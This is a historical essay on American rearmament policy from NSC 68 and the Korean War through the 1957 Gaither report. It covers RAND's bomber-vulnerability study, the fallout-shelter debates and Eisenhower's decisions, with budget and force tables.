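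Even then Truman did not adopt NSC 68. In July he asked Congress for about $10 billion for the war and related increases, and another $4 billion in military aid, mostly for NATO countries. But he told the Bureau of the Budget not to give the military more money than necessary, and he sent the paper back to the NSC for more study. Lay's (1950) *Memorandum of Conversation* lists Nitze and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers at a meeting on NSC 68 on 22 August, eight weeks into the war.

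In September Truman replaced Johnson, the paper's chief opponent, with George Marshall. That same month, General Douglas MacArthur's landing at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, turned the war around. At the end of the month Truman approved NSC 68 as policy for the next four or five years, though he told the NSC that the costs "were not final".

The victory at Inchon then nearly undid the approval by making Truman doubt that he needed such large forces. MacArthur told him in October that organised resistance would end by Thanksgiving, and by early November the Secretary of Defense's office was pressing the Joint Chiefs to cut their plans to fit "a realistic military budget". In Kingdon's terms, the policy window was closing because the crisis appeared to be passing.

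On 25 November, Chinese armies attacked in force and drove the American and allied troops back down the peninsula. In December Truman approved a revised version of the paper, NSC 68/4, asked for another $16.8 billion for defence, and declared a national emergency. The planners moved their target date from mid-1954 to mid-1952. Added to Johnson's old ceiling, the July and December requests brought the total to about $39 billion, three times what Truman had wanted to spend in June.

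The money took longer to spend because the services had to place contracts and train people. Rearden gives these figures. Fiscal years then ended on 30 June, so fiscal 1950 closed five days after the invasion and fairly represents prewar spending.

| | Fiscal 1950 | Fiscal 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence outlays | About $12 billion | $43 billion |
| Active-duty personnel | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
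| Army divisions | 10 | 20 |
| Major Navy combat ships | 238 | 401 |
| Air Force wings | 48 | 98 |
| Defence and related programmes, share of national output | 5.1 percent | 14.5 percent |

Outlays in the two years between were $20 billion and $39 billion.

The political scientist Benjamin Fordham notes that accounts of this buildup nearly always focus on NSC 68. The $43 billion of 1953 was within the range Nitze's group had discussed privately, but a good part of it paid for a war nobody had planned, and Truman's willingness to spend rose and fell with the news from Korea. A plan like NSC 68 probably mattered more for where the rest of the money went. Truman also spent money on Western Europe, atomic weapons, foreign intelligence and radio broadcasts to Communist countries, which a president thinking only about Korea might not have done.

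NSC 68 came too late to be a ready proposal for the Soviet test. It was much closer to ready for the Korean War, because critics had read it before the invasion and Acheson could see Truman whenever he needed to. It lacked only a programme and a cost estimate, which officials were still working on when the war began. Nitze thought the result fell short. In January 1953 he was still warning Acheson that conventional forces were too weak, and in 1957 he argued again for a larger effort when he helped write the Gaither report.

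### A committee of private citizens

Nitze hoped Truman would publish NSC 68 and use it to win public support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* quotes Acheson as saying that NSC 68's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government. But the document stayed secret until 1975, so somebody else had to make the case in public.

On 12 December 1950, Tracy Voorhees, a lawyer and former Under Secretary of the Army, announced the Committee on the Present Danger with James Conant and Vannevar Bush. The danger was Soviet aggression, and the founders wanted to build support for the kind of rearmament NSC 68 called for. (Another group took the same name in 1976.) The committee began with 25 members and soon had 32, including several university presidents, the former Secretary of War Robert Patterson, the union leader David Dubinsky, the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow and the film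 producer Samuel Goldwyn.

These people had little need to lobby from outside, since Conant had advised Nitze on NSC 68 that spring and Voorhees and Patterson had both run parts of the military. *Will It Be a Cold War Redux* (2021), a study from the Institute for China-America Studies, attributes much of the committee's standing to this experience and to the access its leaders kept after they left office. They also had a model in the citizens' group that had campaigned for the Marshall Plan, the American programme of economic aid to Europe, with broadcasts, speakers and friendly witnesses in Congress. Patterson had chaired that group's executive committee in 1947, and Dubinsky had been a member. The new committee used much the same methods, including a weekly radio programme through most of 1951.

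Conant's part in the committee fits reasonably well with his having led the GAC's opposition to the Super a year earlier. Oppenheimer joined the committee as well. Anyone who did not want to defend Western Europe by threatening Soviet cities with hydrogen bombs needed another way to defend it, and the obvious one was with soldiers. *'Present Danger' Group Will Stand Behind UMS* (Simmons, 1950), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports Conant as saying that the members' main interest was an adequate defence for Europe.

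These advocates announced the committee more than fifteen months after the Soviet atomic test, five and a half months after the invasion of South Korea, and seventeen days after the Chinese offensive began. The committee is therefore not an example of advocates who had a plan ready for the shock of 1949. It had a plan for the opportunity the Korean War created, but even then its members mostly adopted proposals that others had already written.

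### American troops for Europe

Truman made the first of these proposals on 9 September 1950, when he announced a substantial increase in American forces in Western Europe on the advice of the Joint Chiefs. Opposition grew over the autumn. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the debate describes a 20 December speech in which former president Herbert Hoover said that Europeans should defend their own continent and that the United States should contribute only air and sea power. On 5 January 1951 Senator Robert Taft told the Senate that Truman had no power to send an army to Europe without Congress's approval.

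The committee replied that month in a statement reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Present Danger Group Asks Army for Europe*. Its members argued that the United States had learned late in both world wars that it had to defend itself in Europe, and that if the Soviet Union took the continent, it would also gain Middle Eastern oil and the uranium of the Belgian Congo. They did not say that a Soviet attack was coming, and they conceded that even Korea did not prove it.

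The Committee had a clever answer to Hoover's main complaint, that Europeans might not do their share. It proposed sending American troops once General Eisenhower, the new NATO commander, decided that the Europeans were making a proper effort and that the combined force could be effective. This turned a dispute about Truman's powers into a question of whether senators trusted Eisenhower, and most did.

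In early April the Senate approved four more divisions, about 100,000 men, to join the two already in Europe. It also declared that Truman should send no more without the consent of Congress. Time called this a stinging vote of no confidence in his conduct of policy, but in a statement of 5 April, Truman (1951) described the resolution as a clear endorsement. He had got the divisions he asked for, though Eisenhower had hoped for as many as 20.

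The committee's contribution is hard to judge. Its side won, but that side also included the administration, the Joint Chiefs and the most popular general in the country, and Chinese troops had been fighting Americans for months. State Department officials were also preparing their own reply to Taft, which they planned to give to a friendly senator. The committee probably helped by having people who did not work for Truman make the same case, but it would be an overstatement to credit it with the vote.

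### Universal service and universal training

The committee itself pushed harder for conscription. Its members backed a plan from the Association of American Universities to draft every man at 18 for up to 27 months. Students already in college could defer for the first few years. Conant and his colleagues prepared to testify for the plan in January 1951.

By then, Charles Cole, the president of Amherst College, had objected that the plan would disrupt education and still not supply enough men. Conant answered that deferments would spread out the disruption, and that any large standing army would need long-term volunteers whether or not everyone served.

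Congress did not pass this plan. In June 1951 it extended the existing draft, accepted the principle of universal military training, and left a five-man commission to work out the details. Universal training was much weaker than universal service. According to The Harvard Crimson's *House Group Approves Most of UMT*, 18-year-olds would train for six months under the commission's plan and then spend seven and a half years in the reserves. The Army could not move them into regular service without Congress's consent.

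The plan was still expensive. The Harvard Crimson's *Committee Studies New UMT Proposal* estimates that training 800,000 men would cost perhaps $4 billion in the first year, or $5,000 for each trainee. The whole defence budget before the Korean War had been about three times that total. In March 1952, Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, won an amendment meant to attract more votes. Dewey Short, an opponent, answered that if Congress never began the programme, it would not have to end it. The House then voted 236 to 162 to send the bill back to committee. Time blamed the defeat on years of watering down the proposal. Marshall had asked for a full year of training in 1945, but the Pentagon had since reduced its request to six months.

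Universal training met the four conditions of readiness much better than NSC 68 did. Its supporters had worked on it since 1945, and its critics had been attacking it for years. The proposal specified the length of training, the number of men and the cost. Its sponsors included Marshall and Vinson, the chairman of the House committee that handled it. It still lost, perhaps partly because of timing. The Senate voted on the troops for Europe little more than four months after the Chinese offensive. The House voted on universal training fifteen months after the offensive, when armistice talks were under way and the ordinary draft was already filling the Army. The cost may also have hurt the proposal, because House members could see what they were voting to spend, while the officials who signed NSC 68 could not.

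Conant was still promoting universal service around the end of 1952, when he and two other committee members discussed it with Eisenhower for several hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant and Ike Discuss Possible Draft*. The committee broke up soon afterwards as Voorhees and others took posts in the new administration, and Congress never enacted either plan.

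## The Gaither panel's plan and the arrival of Sputnik, 1957

The Gaither report grew out of a proposal for fallout shelters. In December 1956 Val Peterson, who ran the Federal Civil Defense Administration, presented a nationwide programme that would have cost $32 billion over eight years, according to the National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the 359th NSC Meeting*. The whole defence budget was then about $38 billion a year. The NSC put off a decision and on 4 April 1957 authorised four studies. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik six months later.

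The fourth study went to a panel of outside experts, who were to compare shelters with other ways of protecting the population. H. Rowan Gaither, the head of the Ford Foundation, agreed in May to direct it. The group, officially named the Security Resources Panel, worked under the science advisers of the Office of Defense Mobilization, part of Eisenhower's executive office.

### How a shelter study became a study of deterrence

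The Security Resources Panel (1957) wrote that it had been asked for a "broad-brush opinion" on active and passive ways to protect civilians. Active defences, such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, shoot at the attacker, while passive defences, such as shelters, reduce the harm from whatever gets through. The panel was also asked to consider the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces. The White House's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Gaither said in his 4 November briefing to Eisenhower that the group had concentrated mainly on the deterrent.

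Robert Sprague, who ran an electrical company and later replaced Gaither as director, credited this change to Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, which did research for the Air Force. In *Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986), recorded for the television series War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, he recalled that Wohlstetter had briefed Gaither, who also chaired RAND's board. Wohlstetter had just finished a study known as R-290. He told Gaither that protecting SAC's bombers would save more people than shelters would, because the Soviet Union would probably not attack a country that could still strike back, and urged him to widen the assignment.

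The biography *America's Cold Warrior* gives Paul Nitze much of the credit. Both accounts could be true, since Wohlstetter reached Gaither at the start and Nitze attended many of the steering committee's morning meetings. Sprague's account is more specific about how the change happened, though he gave it almost thirty years later.

### Wohlstetter's study of the bomber bases

RAND had been working on the problem since the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff asked how well the bomber force would survive an atomic attack. The first phase dealt mainly with overseas bases, but by 1954 the team had turned to long-range missiles. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded that the defences planned for SAC in the 1950s would be useless against a missile that arrived with almost no warning. R-290, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's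 and 1960's* (1956), is dated 1 September 1956, thirteen months before Sputnik.

Its main argument was that deterrence depends on how many bombers a country would have left after a surprise attack, and that the number it has beforehand is a poor measure of this. A large force parked in the open could even invite an attack, because an enemy could win, but only by striking first. The team complained that official war games had missed the danger by assuming that SAC would get plenty of warning, when a sensible attacker would try to give as little as possible.

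In one of RAND's hypothetical attacks, set in 1956, the Soviet Union sends 148 bombers, about two-thirds of them an old propeller-driven type. They fly at night, at a little over 1,000 feet, along routes with poor radar coverage. After losses, breakdowns and navigation errors, they explode 102 bombs on the 35 sites in the United States that held SAC's bombers and most of the American bombs, or about three per site. The bases get an average of about 30 minutes' warning, and many get practically none, but most of SAC's bombers needed hours to get ready for combat. RAND estimated that 95 percent of the aircraft would be lost.

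For a missile attack, RAND assumed that by 1961 SAC would have 55 bases and the Soviet Union would have 250 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), each with a one-megaton warhead. Half of the missiles would miss by more than 5 nautical miles. But the explosion could disable a parked bomber from more than 4 miles away, so each missile that arrived had about a 40 percent chance of damaging the aircraft on the base it targeted.

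Slightly fewer than half of the missiles would work. If 120 arrived, each base would face about 2.2 of them:

share of aircraft undamaged ≈ (1 − 0.4)^2.2 ≈ 0.33

So about two-thirds of SAC's aircraft would be damaged, close to the 70 percent in RAND's more detailed calculation. RAND's figure already assumed that part of the force could take off within 15 minutes. Being able to take off quickly would not help much if nobody saw the missiles coming, so both RAND and the Gaither panel wanted a radar system to detect them.

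The result depends heavily on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. With a dozen of the same quality, about six would arrive and damage roughly 4 percent of the force. The bomber attack did not depend on new weapons in this way, but RAND assumed very good planning. Soviet planners had to know the gaps in American radar coverage and bring dozens of aircraft to their targets at nearly the same time, undetected.

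The team recommended about fifty measures costing $3.4 billion over six years. This was about 5 percent of what the country already planned to spend on SAC and its defences, and the government had to commit only $60 million in the first year. The measures included better radar coverage to the south, faster take-offs, shelters for aircraft and more airfields where bombers could regroup after an attack.

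RAND also calculated what would happen if the Air Force spent the same $3.4 billion on 90 more B-52 bombers and 60 more tankers. With none of it on alert, that larger force could destroy no more than about 8 percent of its targets in Soviet cities after a combined missile and bomber attack. The force protected by RAND's measures could destroy 85 percent. This comparison was the best part of the study because it held the budget constant, so no one could answer it by asking for more bombers.

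### The panel and its sources

More than ninety people took part, including advisers and staff. A steering committee was responsible for the report, and four working groups handled active defence, passive defence, quantitative assessment, and the economic and political questions. William Foster, an executive at the chemical company Olin Mathieson, was co-director. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, led the work on active defence with Hector Skifter, who ran a company that made aircraft instruments.

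Several people from the arguments of 1949 took part in the Gaither study. William Webster, who had worked out how many atomic bombs the plants could make, led the group on passive defence with James Perkins of the Carnegie Corporation. Ernest Lawrence sat on the advisory panel with Robert Lovett, who as Secretary of Defense had wanted to destroy the papers on postponing the first hydrogen bomb test. Isidor Rabi served on a small subcommittee of the government's science advisers that was attached to the study, and Herbert York was a project member. The overlap shows how few people the government consulted on such questions. It doesn't show that they all agreed, since Rabi had opposed the Super and Lawrence had campaigned for it.

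Nitze was also only a project member, but he had spent years on the subject. *America's Cold Warrior* describes his work in 1955 on an MIT study of continental air defence, and in 1956 on a Navy study of submarine warfare that helped lay the basis for ballistic-missile submarines. He helped write the final report, though it is hard to separate his share from the steering committee's. He later recalled calculating with his colleagues that a surprise bomber attack could destroy 90 percent of SAC's bombers on the ground. RAND's estimates for different attacks in 1956 had ranged from 86 to 95 percent.

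In a letter that the Office of the Historian quotes, the steering committee told Eisenhower that the panel had decided early not to "try for invention" but to concentrate on studies that large, experienced groups had already done and relate them to its assignment. Members questioned the people who had written these studies about their assumptions and methods, and some members saw especially sensitive intelligence.

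Besides R-290, at least two of these studies were finished before Sputnik. A subcommittee working for the Joint Chiefs finished a detailed study of air defence on 30 June 1957, and the panel called it excellent. On 1 July an interdepartmental committee reported on five possible shelter programmes, and the panel's own cost estimates for shelters were very close to the committee's.

The Gaither report is the clearest of the nuclear cases for studying preparation. In October 1949 Lawrence had to write a reactor plan in about three days. By the time Sputnik was launched in 1957, about ninety people paid by the government had been at work since the spring, collecting proposals that others had spent months or years developing. The panel was not set up to exploit a crisis, though, and many of its members would have written a similar report if the Soviet launch had failed.

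Checking the panel's studies against one another would catch mistakes in reasoning, but not a mistaken estimate that all of them had used. The panel took its figures for Soviet forces from the intelligence agencies, and many of its studies came from the armed services or organisations that worked for them. RAND was particularly well placed, since its chairman directed the panel and one of its employees served as technical adviser.

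### A September visit to SAC

The steering committee also tried to check the vulnerability argument for itself. Sprague recalled that its first visit to SAC's headquarters in Omaha went badly because General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the bomber force, treated the members as if they had come from the Chamber of Commerce. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, then arranged a second visit for Sprague, Foster, Wiesner and Webster, which Sprague dated to about 16 September.

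LeMay had a large map showing how long the bombers at each base had taken to take off in a recent exercise. Sprague concluded that if the only warning came from radar, none would get away in time. By Sprague's account, LeMay was unconcerned. He said American aircraft were watching the Soviet Union, and if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay agreed and said it was his own policy.

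Wiesner remembered a much milder remark, that LeMay's job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room. Whichever version is right, a plan to strike first does not answer RAND's argument. RAND had warned that signs of a coming attack would always be ambiguous, because Soviet bombers might be massing for an exercise or because the Soviets feared an American attack.

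Sprague's claim that no bomber could have taken off may also be too strong. The National Security Council's minutes (1957) of his private briefing to Eisenhower on 7 November refer to a "relatively small number" of aircraft and record that SAC had improved since the date in question. They do confirm that Sprague considered the problem urgent.

Part of the disagreement was about which bombers to count. The day before that briefing, Sprague had lunch with LeMay and James Douglas, the Secretary of the Air Force. Douglas said that at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague answered that they would take off with skeleton crews, too little fuel to reach the Soviet Union and no bombs, because the attack would have destroyed the bombs on the bases. LeMay told Douglas that Sprague was right. RAND had made the same distinction the year before between aircraft that escape and aircraft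 that are ready to fight.

### What the panel told Eisenhower

The panel presented its report to the NSC on 7 November 1957. The Joint Committee on Defense Production, a different congressional committee from the one McMahon had chaired, reprinted the report with its appendices in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

The panel began with Soviet economic growth. It estimated that Soviet output was a little over a third of American output but growing one and a half times as fast. The Soviet Union spent the equivalent of about $40 billion a year on its armed forces and $17 billion on heavy industry, which together roughly equalled American spending on both. If Soviet military spending kept growing as it had in the 1950s while American military spending stayed flat, it could reach twice the American level within a decade.

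The panel estimated that the Soviet Union had 175 army divisions, 250 to 300 new long-range submarines and enough material for at least 1,500 nuclear weapons. It thought Soviet engineers had "probably surpassed us" in developing ICBMs. The panel conceded in a footnote that none of the numbers could be known precisely, but thought their approximate size was well established.

It then divided the future into four periods. Until 1959 or early 1960, either side might nearly disarm the other by attacking first, and the United States could correct its own weakness by putting SAC on alert. From then until 1961 or 1962, Soviet missiles might leave SAC "almost completely vulnerable". After that, both sides would have many missiles, and shelters might determine whether a country survived. From about 1970, a technical advance such as a reliable missile defence could let either side nearly annihilate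 the other.

The panel thought this timetable made it important to keep trying for an arms agreement. It thought the best time to negotiate might be the months after SAC went on alert, but it did not suggest any terms.

The panel gave highest priority to four groups of measures for deterrence:

1. Protect SAC from bombers. Perhaps 500 aircraft should be able to take off with their weapons before an attack arrived. SAC would also need better radar and anti-aircraft missiles at its bases.
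2. Protect SAC from ICBMs. This meant a new warning radar, take-offs within 7 to 22 minutes, wider dispersal of the aircraft, perhaps to commercial airports, and very strong shelters for many of them.
3. Build more missiles. The first ICBM force would grow from 80 to 600, and the number of intermediate-range missiles, which had to be based overseas to reach the Soviet Union, would grow from 60 to 240. The Navy would get its missile submarines sooner and about three times as many of them.
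4. Strengthen the forces available for small wars, and study whether nuclear weapons would be useful in them.

The first two groups followed RAND's general argument, though the panel disagreed on some details. The panel wanted to extend the northern radar line farther over the oceans so that bombers could not fly around it. RAND had found that a reasonable budget would pay for only a short extension compared with the range of Soviet bombers, and preferred new radar to the south.

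The missile numbers had much less support in R-290. RAND had said that it had not studied how large the force should be. It had also warned that a similar number of Soviet missiles or light bombers could destroy 120 unprotected intermediate-range missiles at eight British bases, and that nobody could count on using those missiles in a war the Soviet Union started. The Gaither panel still wanted 16 squadrons of intermediate-range missiles overseas by the end of 1960. Its plans for the other missiles dealt better with the risk of attack, because it wanted protected bases for nearly all the ICBMs and more submarines, which are hard to find.

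### Shelters and air defence

The panel gave somewhat lower priority to protecting civilians directly. An enemy could defeat the existing air defences by jamming the radars or flying low, and the panel wanted engineers to fix both faults before the country bought much more equipment. It also recommended fallout shelters for everyone, a defence of cities against ICBMs as early as possible, and more research on finding submarines.

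Shelters also mattered for deterrence. If American civilians were unprotected, Soviet leaders and American allies might doubt that a president would use SAC to defend other countries.

For its main shelter estimate, the panel assumed an attack in which 2,500 megatons reached a mix of military and civilian targets. About half of an unprotected population would become casualties. Fallout shelters would cost about $25 billion and prevent nearly half of these casualties. In the population of 200 million that the panel planned for, that was a little under 50 million people, at just over $500 each.

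Adding blast shelters would cost another $20 billion to $30 billion and cut casualties to about 10 percent of the population, preventing about 30 million more casualties at about $600 to $1,000 each. The panel preferred to spend a year on research before deciding whether to build blast shelters. People would have to reach a blast shelter before the explosion, whereas survivors of the blast would have one to five hours to reach a fallout shelter.

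These figures made fallout shelters look like good value, but only if people could live in the country after an attack. The panel was convinced that they could with proper planning, but it admitted that "far too little" was known about how industry would recover or what survivors would need. It proposed stockpiles to last six to twelve months.

### The costs by year

The Gaither plan had a budget for each year, unlike NSC 68, from which Nitze had deliberately omitted cost estimates. The table shows the plan's federal cost by fiscal year, in billions of dollars.

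| | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's protection, missiles and forces for small wars | 2.87 | 4.56 | 5.04 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 19.09 |
| Shelters, air defence and missile defence of cities | 1.86 | 4.38 | 6.88 | 6.01 | 6.00 | 25.13 |
| Whole programme | 4.73 | 8.94 | 11.92 | 9.66 | 8.97 | 44.22 |
| Federal surplus expected without it | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 33.3 |

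Existing taxes would cover the measures for deterrence, with a surplus of only $130 million in 1959. The whole programme would produce deficits in the first four years, the largest being $5.3 billion in 1961, when it would add almost a third to the defence budget. The panel thought the country could afford this, since defence would still take a smaller share of national output than during the Korean War, but it expected higher taxes and some delay to highway construction.

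These projections assumed that the economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year, with no inflation or recession. They may also leave out part of the cost of shelters. The panel estimated that fallout shelters alone would cost about $25 billion and suggested building them over about five years, but its five-year total for all civilian protection, including air and missile defence, was only $25.13 billion. The panel expected some private investment in shelters and further spending after 1963, which could explain why the total is so low.

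The plan also covered much more than equipment. The panel wanted Congress to change the law so that the Secretary of Defense could direct the armed forces through his own staff. It wanted better intelligence on the Soviet Union "even if some risks have to be taken", and nuclear weapons for NATO that would stay in American custody until a war began. It worried that allies would see a shelter programme on its own as a retreat to "Fortress America".

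### What existed before Sputnik

The panel's report does not mention Sputnik. When the satellite was launched on 4 October, the panel had been at work for about five months, and its leaders had already visited SAC. Gaither had fallen ill in September and handed over to Sprague, but the steering committee wrote that the study was by then fully organised and well under way. Gaither later rejoined as an adviser. The final text came almost five weeks after the launch, however, so the panel had time to change it.

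The measures to protect SAC were the best prepared. RAND had written most of their substance a year earlier, had worked out a budget, and had briefed the Air Force repeatedly since 1953. The Air Staff had formally reviewed the first phase of the work, and by the time RAND published R-290, the Air Force was already carrying out some of its recommendations. The panel's most urgent measure, putting bombers on alert, was meant to counter the danger from Soviet bombers and did not depend on Sputnik.

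Plans for shelters were nearly as far along. Peterson's plan dated from December 1956, and the interdepartmental committee had compared the alternatives by July 1957, but experts agreed less about shelters. John McCloy, a banker on the panel's advisory group, told the NSC on 7 November that he still had reservations about them.

The missile programme is harder to date. The United States was already developing all of these missiles, so the panel asked for larger numbers and earlier dates, which its members could have revised in a few weeks. Some wording suggests they did revise parts of the report late. They first recommended an orderly programme for missile-detection radar, then added that "we now believe" a crash programme was vital as well. They also expected a significant Soviet missile force by 1959, whereas RAND had used an estimate of 1960 or 1961. Sputnik may have prompted these changes,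 but so may the Soviet missile test in August.

The panel therefore meets the first three conditions of readiness well on SAC, fairly well on shelters, and only partly on missiles. It also had better access to the president than most advocates get. Its leaders met Eisenhower three times in four days, and he had asked for their advice before Sputnik was launched. But they had no sponsor inside the government who would fight for the whole programme, and Eisenhower had serious doubts about it.

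## What became of the Gaither recommendations, 1957 to 1961

Eisenhower agreed with the Gaither panel that the Air Force should protect its bombers, but he doubted much of the rest. When Gaither briefed him on 4 November 1957, he replied that SAC was probably stronger than the panel thought, because its overseas bases let it spread out its aircraft. He expected bombers to remain the main weapon for another five years and the critical period to come at the end of that time, whereas the panel expected it as early as 1959. He ranked shelters rather low because he did not see how the country could survive as an organised society after losing half its cities and industry.

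According to the White House record of the briefing, Eisenhower thought the hardest problem was keeping up the effort in a free economy. He said Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years but not indefinitely, and he expected the contest to last until the Soviet Union changed from within. He saw that Sputnik had created a chance to win support for such programmes, but he was reluctant to use it. Democracies could apparently win that support only in a crisis, he said, and "we do not think government by crisis is the right process."

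At the NSC meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower asked whether the panel wanted to bring back economic controls, which his administration had abolished on taking office. He said a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever it did to the people. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that if Americans built shelters and their allies could not, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies." He added that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military power was at its height. He feared that a country spending so much on weapons and shelters would lose the economic and political contest already under way. But he endorsed the panel's main point, that the United States had to be able to retaliate.

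The National Security Council made no decision at its November meeting. Eisenhower ended the meeting by suggesting a test of how long its contents would stay secret. The Council sent each recommendation to a department for comment by mid-December. Most went to the Secretary of Defense, so the first formal judgement came from the officials whose plans the panel had criticised. The NSC's staff combined the replies in a paper, NSC 5724/1, dated 16 December.

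### The leaks and the campaign for public support

The Gaither recommendations stayed secret for about two weeks. The New York Herald Tribune carried a front-page story on 23 November, and on 20 December Chalmers Roberts published a long account of the report in The Washington Post. Halperin (1961), in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, relied heavily on Roberts because the report was still classified. Halperin quotes Senator Joseph Clark, who told the Senate that Roberts's article stated the main findings accurately. Halperin thinks the leaks came from both panel members and people inside the administration.

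Some members also wanted to organise support openly, as the Committee on the Present Danger had done in 1950. They discussed the idea in December at a dinner given by William Foster, the panel's co-director, which Vice President Richard Nixon attended. The press learned of the dinner, which embarrassed Nixon, and nobody formed a committee. Gaither stayed out of the campaign. He told reporters that reports of this kind to the president were never published.

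Eisenhower had told the panel's leaders that groups in universities and business should explain the country's defence needs, but he presumably meant them to support his programme rather than a larger one. The Gaither members were in a harder position than their predecessors. Truman had already decided to rearm by the time the Committee on the Present Danger appeared, whereas they had to appeal over the head of a popular president. Halperin cites a field study by the pollster Samuel Lubell, who found that most people talked about Sputnik much as Eisenhower did and were not looking to anyone else for leadership.

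Senator Lyndon Johnson had a better platform as Democratic majority leader and chairman of a subcommittee on military preparedness. The subcommittee opened hearings on 25 November, with Edward Teller as its first witness. The hearings ran into January 1958 and ended with seventeen recommendations, several of them close to the panel's, such as strengthening SAC and speeding up missile programs. But Eisenhower refused to give Johnson the panel's report, arguing that private advisers would not be frank if Congress could read their advice.

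Eisenhower's officials disagreed about releasing the report. Nixon argued, according to the minutes of 6 January (National Security Council, 1958), that the press accounts were "fantastically worse" than the report and that most of the recommendations were already in Roberts's article. The only danger he saw was that releasing the panel's timetable could alarm allies. Robert Cutler, the national security assistant, violently opposed releasing even a summary. Secrecy caused some confusion. On the day of Roberts's article, the columnist Arthur Krock guessed that the panel favoured striking first. He corrected himself two days later, but in March the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, was still complaining to Eisenhower that a secret report recommended preventive war.

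### The decision on shelters

The NSC debated shelters on 16 January. Leo Hoegh, who had replaced Val Peterson as civil defence administrator, asked for a programme costing $22.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Like the panel, he argued that shelters would strengthen deterrence as well as save lives. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records almost every senior official arguing against him:

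- Dulles thought a country could not easily keep up an offensive and a defensive mood at once. Burrowing into the ground would suggest that Americans had lost faith in deterrence.
- Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, said city taxpayers would not pay for shelters that could not protect them from blast. People would support the programme only if the administration gave them "a terrific scare".
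- Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, said that if finished shelters would deter an attack, the Soviet Union might strike before Americans could finish them.
- Nixon doubted that it mattered to the country's survival whether an attack killed 40 million people or 60 million.

The third objection applies to any defence that takes years to build, including the measures for SAC, which Strauss did not oppose. Nixon's objection was a poor reason to refuse, since the difference would presumably have mattered to the other 20 million people. Eisenhower's version was stronger. He said planners should first work out how large a disaster a country could recover from, because shelters would help below that level and be useless above it. Harold Stassen, his disarmament adviser, was almost alone in supporting Hoegh. Stassen accepted that deterrence came first but pointed out that it might fail.

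The officials also disagreed about the allies' shelters. Hoegh listed nine European countries with shelter programmes and said that NATO had criticised the United States for lacking one. Dulles answered that the Europeans were building Second World War-type shelters, which would not protect against a nuclear attack.

Cost was less decisive than one might expect. The Bureau of the Budget calculated that over five years the government could pay for the panel's highest-priority measures and still have a surplus. Adding shelters would create a deficit of $19 billion, and adding the panel's optional measures a deficit of $36 billion. But the budget director said these figures should not settle the question, and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers thought the economy could bear the cost.

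On 21 January, Eisenhower approved NSC Action 1842, which ruled out starting a nationwide programme "now" but accepted the concept of fallout shelter. It also called for specific proposals from a committee by mid-March and scheduled twelve military reports for the rest of the year.

By the time the committee reported, the programme had shrunk greatly. Robert Anderson, the Secretary of the Treasury, still worried that building model shelters around the country would create demand for real ones. Eisenhower had asked about a shelter for his farm and learned that one for 14 or 15 people would cost $25,000 to $30,000, or about $2,000 per person, some sixteen times Hoegh's average. He said his neighbours could not afford one and would conclude that only the rich were being protected. Dulles complained that nobody had ever told him what to store in his basement.

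The NSC settled for research, a national survey, shelters in new federal civilian buildings, up to $12.5 million for public education in the first year, and up to $6 million for prototypes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 360th NSC Meeting* (1958). The two sums together were less than a thousandth of what Hoegh had asked for in January.

### Bombers, missiles and the Pentagon

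The panel did much better on its military recommendations. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told the NSC on 6 January that his department's plans would cost perhaps half as much as the panel's. The main figures by late April, from the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 363d Meeting of the National Security Council*, compare with the panel's as follows:

| | Plans when the panel reported | Panel's recommendation | Department of Defense plan, April 1958 |
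|---|---|---|---|
| SAC aircraft ready to take off on warning | A small number | Perhaps 500 | 150 by July 1958, rising to 480 by mid-1961 |
| ICBMs by mid-1963 | 80 | 600 | 130, with no increase yet |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 60 | 240 | 180 by early 1961 |
| Missile submarines | 3 (the panel counted 6) | 18 | Up to 8 |

Eisenhower said in January that the alert and the power to retaliate interested him more than anything else in the report. He asked General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how long it would take to get 15 heavy bombers off each of SAC's 31 bases. Twining said about 20 minutes under ideal conditions. That would put 465 aircraft in the air, close to the panel's figure, though 20 minutes was more warning than many bases could count on.

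The Air Force's Strategic Air Command put its first bombers on continuous ground alert on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik and five weeks before the panel reported, so neither originated the alert. The command had about a third of its force on alert by 1960. The panel and Sputnik probably helped get money for this, since Eisenhower asked Congress in January 1958 for about $1.3 billion extra for the alert, more bomber bases, warning radar and missiles.

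Other protective measures went more slowly. In April Quarles was discouraged about moving bombers to commercial airports. He planned to speed up only one of the three missile-warning radars, the one at Thule in Greenland, which would provide about three-quarters of the coverage. The three together would cost more than $1 billion, and Cutler said the panel's estimate had been very low. The other two radars followed by 1963.

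The clearest sign of the panel's influence on missile policy is the number of intermediate-range missile squadrons. The Pentagon had planned 8 and the panel wanted 16. Quarles recommended 12 and told Eisenhower that this was a compromise. He also needed missiles for the deployment promised to NATO. Eisenhower agreed, though he would have preferred a more austere programme.

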